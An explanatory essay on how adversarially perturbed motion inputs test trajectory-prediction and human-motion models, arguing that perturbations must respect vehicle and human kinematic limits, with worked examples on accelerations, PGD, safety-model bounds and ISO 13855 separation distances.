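# Human kinematic limits and the meaning of perturbed inputs in robotics and trajectory prediction

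## What is being tested when a motion is perturbed?

Automated vehicles, and robots that work near people, rely on software that uses the recent motion of nearby people and vehicles. Researchers test this software by slightly altering a recorded motion and looking for failures. The altered recording is called a perturbed input. Bodies and cars can move only within kinematic limits, which are bounds on position, speed, acceleration, path curvature, joint angle or bone length. For example, a car cannot brake from 50 kilometres an hour to a standstill in a tenth of a second, and a forearm does not change length from one moment to the next. A motion that stays within these limits is feasible. Many published perturbed inputs are not feasible, which makes it hard to tell what the failures on them show about safety.

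### A car about to turn left

Most of this testing concerns trajectory prediction, which means forecasting where a road user will be over the next few seconds from where it has been over the last few. In an automated vehicle, perception software detects and tracks the surrounding traffic, prediction extends those tracks into the future, planning chooses a path that avoids them, and control operates the steering and brakes. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that errors in one stage carry over to later ones, so a bad forecast can lead to a bad manoeuvre.

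*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,024 left turns that sixteen people drove in a simulator. In each, a car is about to turn across the path of an oncoming automated vehicle, called the ego vehicle, which is the one under test. The ego vehicle must forecast the car's next twelve positions from its last twelve, which are a tenth of a second apart. The paper sets the moment of prediction at the last point where the ego vehicle could still stop before the intersection, so that a wrong forecast might leave no time to correct it.

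Every test of this kind involves an observed past *X*, which the model receives; a predicted future *Ŷ*, which it outputs; and a recorded future *Y*, which it never receives. The tester uses *Y* as the reference because it records where the car actually went. The time spans vary. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, used three driving datasets in which the model receives two or three seconds of past motion and must predict the next three to six seconds.

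Two scores dominate. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and recorded positions over the *T* predicted steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone:

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t-y_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert \hat{y}_T-y_T\rVert$$

Suppose the car starts at the origin at 4 metres per second and turns left, while the model forecasts that it will speed up and go straight on. With one step per second and positions in metres:

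| Step | Recorded position | Predicted position | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (8, 1) | (8, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (11, 4) | (14, 0) | 5 |

The ADE is (0 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 2 metres and the FDE is 5 metres. The ADE looks modest even though the forecast puts the car on the wrong road, because the predicted and actual paths barely differ in the first two seconds.

One past can lead to several futures. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car in a lane marked for both straight ahead and left, which may do either. Models therefore tend to produce several paths, or a probability distribution over paths, although the recording contains only one. Schumann and colleagues drew a hundred predictions per scene and averaged the error over all of them. Many benchmarks score only the best prediction in the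 set, which favors a model with one good guess among many bad ones.

Neither score depends on the direction of the error. A forecast that is two metres too far forward scores the same as one that strays two metres into the ego vehicle's lane, though only the second is likely to make the ego vehicle brake. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured the average error to the left, right, front and back, and took half a lane width, about 1.85 metres, as the point at which a sideways error would probably change what the ego vehicle does.

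### Skeletons, and robots that respond to people

A single point represents a car's position fairly well, but it is a poor description of a person reaching for a tool. Systems that process human motion usually take a skeleton, which is a list of joint positions for each frame. *Toward Universal Skeleton-Based Action Recognition across Heterogeneous Skeletons and Open Vocabularies* (2026) uses datasets with between 17 and 25 joints per body. The largest, NTU-120, contains 114,480 recordings of 120 actions, made with Microsoft's Kinect depth cameras. With 25 joints in three dimensions, each frame has 75 numbers.

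Some systems that take skeletons as input are recognisers, which label the whole sequence, for example as "drinking" or "standing up", and fail when the label is wrong. Others predict future poses from past ones, much as trajectory prediction does for a car's path, and their error is averaged over joints and time steps. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-constrained Attack against Convolution-based Human Motion Prediction*, illustrate the danger of a wrong prediction with a robot arm that shares a workspace with people. If the arm steers around where it expects a worker to be, a wrong forecast can make it hit the worker.

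A robot policy is the rule, now often a trained neural network, that turns sensor readings into the robot's next action. A policy that responds to people might have the robot hand over a cup, stop or step aside. A test of such a policy therefore counts collisions, injuries or spoiled tasks, and distances in metres matter only insofar as they lead to these outcomes. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists physical injury among the possible results of attacks on this kind of human-robot interaction.

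There is far more evidence for cars than for robots. In their survey, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues attribute this to data. They note that roads resemble one another and driving has large shared benchmarks, while homes, offices and factories differ, robots have different bodies and sensors, and robotics has no agreed prediction lengths or evaluation rules.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation set

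Random changes to a motion sometimes cause a failure, but testers usually search for failures deliberately. An adversarial example is a perturbed input chosen by optimisation to make the tested system fail. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term more broadly, for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not the attacker started from an ordinary recording.

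Without some restriction the exercise is trivial, since anyone can break a forecast by replacing the car's past with nonsense. A test therefore needs a perturbation set, the collection of all alterations it allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this set the centre of their definition of robustness. Write *δ* for an alteration, *C* for the perturbation set, *f* for the model and *E* for its error. The worst the model can do on one recording is then

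$$\max_{\delta\in C}\; E\big(f(X+\delta),\,Y\big)$$

A model is robust on that recording if this maximum is small. "Robust" therefore has meaning only relative to *C*, because the same forecaster can pass with one set and fail badly with a larger one.

For images, *C* usually lets every pixel change by up to some small amount *ε*. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states the underlying assumption that a change this small leaves the right answer the same. For example, a picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a cat. The assumption needs checking for motion, because a car whose past has been shifted may no longer be able to follow its recorded future.

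Requiring a perturbation to be small is only one possible rule. Gilmer and colleagues describe a range of rules. The strictest allows only changes that no human could detect, others allow changes that preserve the content or arouse no suspicion, and the loosest allows any change. They argue that the choice should depend on the situation. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match wants to evade automatic detection, but the viewers will tolerate obvious cropping. A test that allowed only invisible changes would miss what such people actually do.

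### How testers search the set

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard way of searching for the maximum. It alternates between two moves. In the form that Schumann and colleagues use, with *m* counting the rounds:

$$\hat{\delta}^{\,m-1}=\delta^{\,m-1}-\alpha\,\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L}$$

$$\delta^{\,m}=\underset{v\in C}{\arg\min}\;\lVert v-\hat{\delta}^{\,m-1}\rVert$$

The first line is the gradient step. The gradient ∇ gives how much the loss 𝓛 would change if each coordinate of each observed position moved slightly. The loss here is the prediction error with its sign reversed, so reducing the loss increases the error. *α* sets the length of the step. The second line is the projection, which replaces the result with the nearest alteration inside the perturbation set if the step has left that set.

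Suppose the set allows each position to shift sideways by at most 0.5 metres, and the gradient pushes one position 0.3 metres to the left each round. After the first round the shift is 0.3 metres, which is allowed, so the projection doesn't change it. The second round makes it 0.6 metres, and the projection brings it back to 0.5. The position then stays at that limit while others keep moving. Schumann and colleagues ran a hundred rounds with slowly shrinking steps.

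PGD can stop at a local peak and miss a higher one elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found that the peaks were far apart but almost equally high. This is good evidence that PGD is a strong attack on the kind of image classifiers they studied. It doesn't establish the same for trajectories, where the perturbation sets can have much more awkward shapes. In either case, a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

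The method also needs the model's gradients, and so requires access to its inner workings (a white-box setting). Black-box methods need only the model's outputs. Zhang and colleagues used ten candidate alterations and repeatedly adjusted them according to how much error each one caused. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an altered path that already causes the failure and moves it back towards the original in steps, checking only whether the failure persists and keeping the steps where it does. It ends with the smallest alteration it can find that still causes the failure, whereas PGD searches for the largest error.

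### Pixels and positions

These methods came from work on images, where each pixel can be changed independently. If one pixel is brightened slightly, the result is still an image that a camera might have taken, or close to it. This approach transfers badly to the successive positions of a moving object. Velocity is the difference between neighbouring positions and acceleration is the difference between neighbouring velocities, so changing one position also changes both.

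A car travelling at a steady 10 metres per second, sampled every tenth of a second, passes through 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres. Shifting only the middle point by 20 centimetres, to 2.2 metres, would hardly show on a map. But it changes the speeds between points from a constant 10 metres per second to 10, 12, 8 and 10, and the accelerations from zero to +20, −40 and +20 metres per second squared. Forty metres per second squared is about four times the acceleration of gravity, far beyond the braking ability of an ordinary road car.

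In general, shifting a single point by *ε* changes the acceleration there by 2*ε*/Δ*t*², where Δ*t* is the time between samples. Two of the three datasets that Zhang and colleagues used have half a second between samples. At that spacing, the same 20-centimetre shift changes the acceleration by only 1.6 metres per second squared, which any driver could produce. So a bound in metres alone does not determine whether the motions within it are feasible.

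Skeletons are even more constrained, because bones link the positions within each frame and time links one frame to the next. Moving a wrist without moving the elbow usually changes the length of the forearm. Wang, He and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* that an image has thousands of degrees of freedom and a skeleton has fewer than a hundred, which leaves little room to hide an alteration. A small change to one joint is easy to notice, and a small change to one frame makes the figure jitter. They conclude that, for skeletons, the size of a perturbation doesn't reliably predict whether people will notice it. Size also doesn't show whether anyone could perform the motion, and a model's failure on a motion that nobody could perform may tell us little about its robustness.

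### Attackers, worst cases and training data

Researchers run these tests for different reasons, and the reason affects which perturbation set makes sense.

One reason to perturb a motion is to simulate an attacker. In the scenario of Zhang and colleagues, someone drives a car near an automated vehicle along a carefully computed path. The car goes straight, but the automated vehicle forecasts a lane change and brakes, which could cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. The attacker must know the prediction model or be able to query it, guess how the surrounding traffic will move over the next few seconds, and then follow the path exactly, perhaps by letting software drive. The path must therefore be one that a car can physically drive. Carlini and colleagues remark that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars, and Gilmer and colleagues want any paper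 that appeals to security to describe at least one plausible case.

Searching for worst-case inputs is useful even when nobody is attacking the system. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the fault, whereas a deliberate search might find it quickly. If a strong search finds no failing input, that is good evidence that one will not arise by accident either. A successful search is weaker evidence that the system will fail in practice, because it shows only that a failing input exists somewhere in the set, not how often, if ever, that input would occur.

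Perturbed inputs also serve as training data. In the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, an inner optimisation finds the alteration of each training example that most increases the model's error, and an outer one adjusts the model to reduce that error. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) adapted this method to driving. Zhang and colleagues decided against it because it requires too much computation and protects poorly against attacks with goals other than the one used in training. Instead, they added random alterations within physical bounds to the training data and smoothed the paths, which together cut the error under attack by 28 per cent.

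*A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) reports that training on altered motion often makes a model worse on unaltered recordings, which are much closer to what the vehicle will meet on nearly every trip. Some loss of everyday accuracy may be worth accepting to protect against rare but possible manoeuvres, but it is much harder to justify when the altered motions are ones no driver or pedestrian could make.

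## Why does an impossible motion say little about robustness?

A tester who reports that a forecaster failed on a perturbed recording usually wants to conclude that it may one day mispredict the motion of a real car. That conclusion follows only if four conditions hold.

1. *Possible input.* The altered motion could reach the system in use.
2. *Valid reference.* The answer that the tester scores against is still correct after the alteration.
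3. *Sufficient likelihood.* People or vehicles move in this way often enough for the failure to matter.
4. *Avoidable failure.* A good system could have succeeded with the information it had.

A perturbation that meets all four is meaningful, because a failure on it is evidence about how the system would behave in use.

### What goes wrong without each condition

A trained forecaster produces an output for any list of numbers in the right format, including one in which a car jumps half a metre sideways and back in a fifth of a second. Only a tiny part of those lists occurs in traffic, and even a large mistake on the rest harms nobody. However, the forecaster receives a tracker's estimate of the car's position, so a sensor fault or a deliberate deception can give it a motion that no car made. Most published tests still treat the perturbed input as a path that somebody drives, and those tests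 meet the first condition only if the path is feasible.

The recorded trajectory can be the wrong reference even when the altered input is physically possible. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) describe a driver who intends to turn left, and an alteration that leaves the car in a state from which it can no longer make the turn. If the forecaster then predicts that the car will go straight on, the prediction is correct for the altered car, but its displacement error is large because it is measured against the recorded left turn.

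Vehicle regulation already uses something close to the conditions on likelihood and avoidability. A 2021 United Nations rule on automated lane keeping forbids the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) point out in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* that the rule put no number on either term. They call a scenario foreseeable if the chance of meeting it in real life is above a set threshold, and a collision preventable if a skilled and attentive human driver would avoid it. A car cutting in with a metre to spare may be foreseeable even if the collision is not preventable. The same UN forum has since approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Their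 January draft used a competent and careful human driver as its benchmark, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

An impossible motion tends to miss all four of these conditions together, while a feasible one can miss some and meet others. If no car can make the motion, its likelihood in traffic is zero. No real car has ever continued from such a past, so there is no observed future to compare the forecast with, and it is hard to say what a correct forecast would have been. The partial exception is a brief glitch in an otherwise ordinary track. The forecaster should ignore the glitch and predict the recorded future, and one that can't do so has a real problem with noisy data. The tester should report this as a finding about sensor errors.

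### From a shift in position to a change in acceleration

Testers rarely set out to create impossible motions. They limit how far each position may move, often to less than a metre, so the changes look small on a map. But because positions determine velocities, shifting a position by *ε* changes the acceleration by 2*ε*/Δ*t*².

Let *x*(*t*) be the position at sample *t*, with a time Δ*t* between samples. The average velocities just before and just after sample *t* are

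$$v_{\text{before}}=\frac{x(t)-x(t-1)}{\Delta t}\qquad\qquad v_{\text{after}}=\frac{x(t+1)-x(t)}{\Delta t}$$

Acceleration is the change in velocity divided by the time it takes, so

$$a(t)\approx\frac{v_{\text{after}}-v_{\text{before}}}{\Delta t}=\frac{x(t+1)-2x(t)+x(t-1)}{\Delta t^2}$$

Moving the single point *x*(*t*) forward by *ε* changes the acceleration at *t* by −2*ε*/Δ*t*², because *x*(*t*) appears in the formula with a factor of −2. It also appears with a factor of 1 in the formulas for the samples on either side, so their accelerations change by +*ε*/Δ*t*² each. The car has to lurch forward, brake twice as hard and lurch forward again.

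The sampling rate matters more than the size of the shift because Δ*t* is squared in the calculation. The last column below reverses the calculation and gives the largest shift of a single point that changes the acceleration by no more than 9 metres per second squared. *Massive Trajectory Matching and Construction from Aerial Videos* (2022) uses that figure as the physical limit for both accelerating and braking, and about 3 as the limit of comfort.

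| Time between samples | Change in acceleration from a 0.2 m shift | Largest shift within 9 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 40 m/s² | 4.5 cm |
| 0.2 s | 10 m/s² | 18 cm |
| 0.5 s | 1.6 m/s² | 1.1 m |

Larger shifts can be easier to drive than smaller ones. Suppose the driver brakes by an extra 1 metre per second squared throughout a track of twelve positions, a tenth of a second apart. After 1.1 seconds the car is ½ × 1 × 1.1² ≈ 0.6 metres behind its recorded position, which is three times the shift in the table with a fortieth of the acceleration. Moving the whole track one metre to the side doesn't change the acceleration at all. By contrast, moving neighbouring points by *ε* in alternate directions changes the acceleration by 4*ε*/Δ*t*², twice as much as moving a single point.

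Sideways shifts can also exceed the limit on path curvature. A car at 4 metres per second covers 40 centimetres between samples taken a tenth of a second apart. If one point moves 20 centimetres to the left, the car must head about 27 degrees left of its original direction and then, one sample later, 27 degrees right of it. That turn has a radius of about half a metre, while an ordinary car needs around five metres.

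The tester therefore has to bound acceleration and curvature as well as distance, and state the sampling interval at which the bounds apply. If an optimiser moves points independently, nothing keeps the path smooth, and a jagged path may well cause more error. Zhang and colleagues noticed that even with some physical bounds, their attack paths changed acceleration frequently, which was rare in normal driving.

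Coarse sampling doesn't solve the problem, because it can hide accelerations that a car couldn't manage. The formula gives a weighted average of the true acceleration over the two intervals around a point. If that average exceeds the car's limit, the true acceleration must have exceeded it at some moment. A low average doesn't show that the car stayed within its limit, since hard acceleration and hard braking within the same second can cancel out. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses data at two samples per second and treats accelerations calculated directly from such sparse positions as too inaccurate to show whether a path is realistic, so it first reconstructs a denser path between the recorded points.

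But fine sampling magnifies measurement error. In *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008) apply the same formula to positions with independent random errors of standard deviation *σ*, and find that the error in acceleration has a standard deviation of √6 *σ*/Δ*t*². At fifteen samples per second, errors of 2 centimetres in position become errors of about 11 metres per second squared. One of the raw motorway datasets they examined was sampled at that rate, and two thirds of its accelerations were beyond ±3 metres per second squared. If those values were accurate, the drivers would have switched between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. A tester who applies limits to unsmoothed recordings may find that the original motion breaks them before it is perturbed.

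The same arithmetic applies to skeletons. At 30 frames per second, moving a wrist by one centimetre in a single frame changes its acceleration by 18 metres per second squared, a violent jolt for a hand holding a cup. Wang and colleagues, who attacked systems that recognise actions from skeletons, found that they had to keep both positions and accelerations close to the original. Observers thought the resulting motions looked more natural than ones made by limiting joint displacement alone, even though the displacements were generally larger. This supports Wang and colleagues' warning against judging a perturbation by its size. The experiment measured how natural the motions looked, which is not quite the same as whether a body could perform them, but jitter and changing bone lengths make a motion less plausible by either measure.

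### Two explanations for one error

If a tester ignores human kinematic limits and perturbs the positions freely, a large error may not mean that the model is fragile. A very simple forecaster shows why.

This forecaster has no learned parameters. It calculates the car's speed from its last two positions and assumes that the speed will stay the same. If a car is travelling at a steady 10 metres per second, sampled every tenth of a second, and the tester moves its last observed position forward by 20 centimetres, the forecaster calculates a speed of 12 metres per second. Its error is 0.4 metres at the first predicted step and grows by 0.2 metres with each further step. Over twelve steps, this gives an ADE of 1.5 metres and an FDE of 2.6 metres.

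The forecaster's prediction was reasonable given its input, even though those scores would look alarming in a results table. If a car really had reached 12 metres per second, predicting from that speed would be right. The error comes from a jump in speed that would have needed an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared. The test does measure whether a forecaster smooths away an implausible last point, but it provides almost no evidence about how well the forecaster handles unusual driving.

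Most earlier attacks limited displacement and reported a large drop in accuracy. Schumann and colleagues argue that this drop probably comes less from a failure of the model than from inputs that are physically impossible and far outside the training data. But an input can be absent from the training data and still be physically possible. A hard emergency stop may be one example, and a model that fails on it has a weakness worth fixing. When a test mixes such stops with motions that no car could make, a single error score can't show which of them caused the errors.

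In their experiment, the forecaster had an ADE of 0.115 metres on unaltered left turns. An attack that shifted positions directly raised it to 4.045 metres, but required average accelerations far beyond any car's ability. An attack that altered the control inputs, which kept the paths drivable, raised it only to 1.030 metres. Its largest displacements were slightly greater (0.84 metres on average, against 0.77), so displacement can't account for the difference. Feasibility probably accounts for much of it but perhaps not all, because the drivable attack could change acceleration by at most 2 metres per second squared at any moment, a stricter limit than physics requires.

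Adding a constraint on the car's future path reduced the ADE further, to 0.250 metres. This drop is harder to interpret because the largest displacement also fell, to 0.15 metres, and a smaller alteration would normally increase the error less.

Cao and colleagues identify a related problem that also affects drivable paths. When a car's past path is altered by a large amount, the forecast may change because the model is vulnerable or because the altered path suggests a different manoeuvre. A car that has drifted most of a metre towards the next lane may look like it is changing lanes, and a lane change is then a reasonable prediction from that motion.

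### Objections

A model that gives a bad answer on an impossible input has still failed, and the same flaw may show up on possible inputs, but the way to find out is to test possible ones. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) reports drivable attacks on recordings of German roundabouts, with displacements of at most 25 centimetres. The error of Trajectron++, a widely used forecaster, rose from 0.116 to 4.989 metres, while that of a second model, ADAPT, rose only from 0.537 to 0.655 metres. Attacks that respect the limits can therefore still expose a serious weakness, in this case in the model that was more accurate on ordinary data. These results are far better evidence of fragility than an equally large error on a motion that nobody could drive.

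Another objection comes from people who want guarantees. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, calculate a certified radius for pedestrian forecasters, meaning a size of perturbation up to which the prediction provably stays within stated bounds. A proof of this kind may cover many motions that no pedestrian could make, and it is none the worse for that. Let *F* be the feasible perturbations inside a larger set *C*. For the same model and the same reference,

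$$\max_{\delta\in F}E\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in C}E$$

If the worst error over *C* is acceptable, then so is the worst error over *F*. But a large error somewhere in *C* may come from an impossible motion, which leaves the worst error over *F* unknown. A worst-case test that includes impossible motions is therefore much more useful when the system passes than when it fails. A guarantee over *C* can also be needlessly hard to obtain, because the system has to handle inputs it will never encounter.

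The objection that matters most in practice is that fixed limits may exclude real emergencies. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) warns that models with assumed constraints may be too inflexible to reproduce evasive manoeuvres, because drivers in danger are likely to act in extreme ways. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) reports that how quickly drivers increase their braking depends strongly on urgency. Everyday stops are therefore a poor guide to emergency ones.

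Crashes and near-crashes lie in the tails of driving data, so a filter for outliers would throw away the same values that researchers use to find them. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* describes a large American study of everyday driving in which researchers ran a dozen search algorithms over 5,512,900 trip files and then checked the results by hand. They confirmed 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, or about one event in 1,300 trips. The search for hard braking had the highest share of genuine events. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) gives a higher count of near-crashes for the same programme, about 7,000, and describes a similar search for harsh acceleration and swerving.

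Limits based on a dataset's average can exclude motions that real drivers produce. Zhang and colleagues limited speeds, accelerations and rates of change of acceleration to within three standard deviations of the dataset's average, partly to exclude outliers. If ordinary accelerations have a standard deviation of 1 metre per second squared around zero, the cut-off is 3 metres per second squared. *A Method for Vehicle Collision Risk Assessment through Inferring Driver's Braking Actions* (2020) sorted 3,374 near-crash events from thirty days of real driving by how hard the driver braked, and the top band ran from 5 to 8 metres per second squared. The cut-off would exclude every event in that band.

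A limit based on what the car can do, about 9 metres per second squared, keeps all of those emergency stops and still excludes the acceleration of 40 metres per second squared that comes from moving one point by 20 centimetres. The objection is therefore a good reason not to define feasible motion by typical behaviour, but not a reason to drop physical limits.

Limits based on the extremes of a dataset can be too loose. Cao and colleagues note that accelerations in nuScenes, a common driving dataset, reach more than 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can reach. Schumann and colleagues used simulator data with several collisions, whose high accelerations and curvatures widened the limits for every other recording. They suggest setting the limit at a quantile of the data and relaxing it only for recordings that already exceed it.

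The figure of 9 does not apply to collisions, because it describes what a car can do with its own engine, brakes and tyres. A car hit by another vehicle can briefly accelerate much faster, and an automated vehicle behind it still has to respond. Testing that response requires a separate set of perturbations, with limits based on the physics of impacts.

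## What limits do human bodies and drivers set, and where do the numbers come from?

The limit of 9 metres per second squared for a car comes from the physics of its tyres. Limits can also come from measurements of human bodies, recordings of traffic and safety standards, and the numbers vary widely. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, report that European safety tests move a child dummy into the road at 1.4 metres per second (5 kilometres an hour), while people can run at more than 10 metres per second. A safety standard for machinery uses 1.6 metres per second, and the fastest pedestrian in a set of recordings from Aachen reached 8.2. A tester checking whether a perturbed path is feasible should start from the top running speed, because the lower figures describe what people did in one place or what engineers agreed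 to assume.

### Tyres, steering and weather

A car accelerates, brakes and turns through the friction between its tyres and the road. If *μ* is the coefficient of friction and *g* the acceleration of gravity, the car's combined acceleration cannot exceed *μg*:

$$\sqrt{a_{\text{forward}}^2+a_{\text{sideways}}^2}\;\le\;\mu g\qquad\qquad a_{\text{sideways}}=v^2\kappa$$

Here *v* is the speed and *κ* is the path curvature (one divided by the turn's radius). On dry asphalt *μ* is about 0.9, which gives a limit of about 9 metres per second squared. Braking and turning share this grip, so a driver who brakes at 6 metres per second squared has about 6.7 left for turning. If a tester limits each separately to 9, the perturbation set will include combined accelerations of almost 13, which an ordinary car can't reach.

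At low speeds, steering limits how tightly a car can turn, with a minimum radius of about five metres. Above about 24 kilometres an hour, tyre grip limits it more than steering does. At 50 kilometres an hour, the tightest possible turn has a radius of about 21 metres, so a curvature limit taken from parking manoeuvres is far too loose for normal traffic.

The weather matters even more. Graubohm and colleagues use 6.5 metres per second squared as the lower end of what conventional cars achieve in emergency braking, and warn that winter conditions can reduce this to less than 1. Excluding the driver's reaction time, a car at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 11 metres to stop at a deceleration of 9 metres per second squared, 15 metres at 6.5, and 96 metres at 1. A perturbed path that is feasible on a dry road may therefore be impossible on snow.

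### How fast people can move

A human elbow bends through roughly 145 degrees but hardly extends beyond straight. Graubohm and colleagues report that young children can run at about 2.8 metres per second, twice the speed of the dummy in the European tests.

Limits on acceleration are much harder to find. Pereira and Althoff, in *Overapproximative Human Arm Occupancy Prediction for Collision Avoidance*, knew of no complete set of maximum accelerations for arm joints, so they measured them. They asked 38 people aged 18 to 49 to punch forwards and to sweep their arms between extreme positions as fast as possible, while cameras recorded markers on their arms 120 times a second. The highest elbow accelerations were 676 radians per second squared in the bending direction and 524 in the straightening direction. For a wrist 25 centimetres from the elbow, the higher figure amounts to about 170 metres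 per second squared, or 17 times the acceleration of gravity.

These figures are approximate, and the measured maximum depends a great deal on what experimenters ask people to do. Pereira and Althoff cite an older experiment in which the average maximum was close to 800 radians per second squared, though one movement reached 1,200 and was painful. They also cite a study for a rehabilitation device that found accelerations about one-thirtieth of theirs, because nobody in it was trying to move fast.

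### What a safety model must assume about traffic

An automated vehicle that prepared for everything other road users could physically do would hardly move, so its designers have to assume that some behaviour won't happen. IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out the minimum assumptions that a safety model must make. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, describe how it works. Each assumption is a bound on a kinematic property of another road user:

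- speed, acceleration and braking, both forwards and sideways
- heading, and how quickly it changes
- how far the road user wanders sideways while moving forward
- response time

In each scenario, the relevant properties are those that could bring the other road user closer to the ego vehicle. When the ego vehicle follows a car, the only relevant property is how hard that car might brake. When the two drive side by side, sideways speed and acceleration matter instead. Most of the bounds are maxima, but braking also needs a minimum, because the ego vehicle has to assume that a driver close behind it will brake at least that hard.

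The bounds should cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which Certad and colleagues define as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This is narrower than feasibility because it may exclude manoeuvres that a car could perform but drivers almost never attempt. Like the UN rule on lane keeping, the definition gives no number, so designers must decide how rare a manoeuvre has to be before they exclude it.

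Certad and colleagues extracted values from uniD, a dataset recorded by drone over the campus of RWTH Aachen University. It covers almost three hours of weekday traffic on a road with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, filmed at 25 frames per second, and includes 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Their program treated each car in turn as the ego vehicle, searched for four scenarios from the standard, and took the largest value it found as the bound. The table gives some of the results in metres per second squared, with the number of cases in brackets.

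| Position of the other road user | Property | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Motorcyclists | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the ego vehicle | Sideways acceleration | 0.59 (4,416) | 0.42 (73) | 0.84 (92) | 1.18 (2,832) |
| Ahead of it | Braking | 0.95 (3) | 2.46 (132) | 1.94 (17) | 2.01 (328) |
| Behind it, with another ahead | Forward acceleration | 0.90 (2) | 1.79 (130) | 2.15 (20) | 2.66 (352) |
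| Crossing without a crosswalk | Forward acceleration | 6.45 (1,464) | 2.36 (173) | – | – |

In the crossing scenario, the highest speeds were 8.24 metres per second for pedestrians and 13.13 for cyclists.

Some of these bounds are too narrow to rely on. Certad and colleagues caution that the two following scenarios had too few pedestrians. The braking figure for vehicles is based on 328 cases, but three hours on a campus road are unlikely to include many emergencies. A car that brakes at 2.01 metres per second squared from 50 kilometres an hour takes 48 metres to stop, while one that brakes at 6.5 takes 15. A vehicle that assumes the car ahead will brake no harder than 2.01 could hit it in an emergency stop.

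Other bounds may be too wide, because a maximum can come from a single bad frame. The crossing pedestrians had a top sideways acceleration of 6.04 metres per second squared but a top sideways speed of only 0.22 metres per second. Anyone accelerating sideways from rest at that rate would exceed that speed within one frame, so the acceleration is probably tracking noise. The method also fails for minimum braking, because it takes the smallest value recorded. For vehicles this was 0.0001 metres per second squared, and at that rate a car would need more than a day to stop from 50 kilometres an hour. A cut-off based on a quantile or on standard deviations would be less sensitive to bad frames, but it still wouldn't account for emergencies that nobody recorded.

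### From walking speed to separation distance

In factories, the usual source of limits is ISO 13855, the international standard for positioning safeguards such as light curtains and laser scanners around dangerous machines. A safeguard has to be far enough from the machine that the machine stops before a person who triggers the safeguard can reach it. The standard calls this the separation distance, *S*. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives the formula in the current edition:

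$$S=(K\times T)+D_{DS}+Z$$

*K* is the speed of approach, which is 2,000 millimetres per second for hands and arms and 1,600 for walking. *T* is the time from detecting the person to making the machine safe. *D*<sub>DS</sub> allows for how far someone can reach past the safeguard before triggering it, and *Z* for other factors such as measurement error and worn brakes. If the faster speed gives a distance of more than 500 millimetres, the engineer may recalculate with the slower speed, but the final distance must be at least 500 millimetres.

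Suppose the sensor and controls take 0.05 seconds to respond, the robot takes 0.27 seconds to stop, and the engineer adds a tolerance of 0.03 seconds, giving a *T* of 0.35 seconds. Let *D*<sub>DS</sub> be 100 millimetres and *Z* be 50 millimetres. At 2,000 millimetres per second, *S* is 700 + 100 + 50 = 850 millimetres. Because this is more than 500 millimetres, the engineer may use 1,600 millimetres per second instead, which gives 560 + 100 + 50 = 710 millimetres.

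ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition, describes its speeds as proven in practice, but neither is a limit of the human body. The standard excludes running, jumping and falling, applies only to people aged 14 and over, and notes that other kinds of approach can be faster or slower. A person running towards the robot at 5 metres per second would cover the 710 millimetres in 0.14 seconds, while the robot would need 0.35 seconds to stop.

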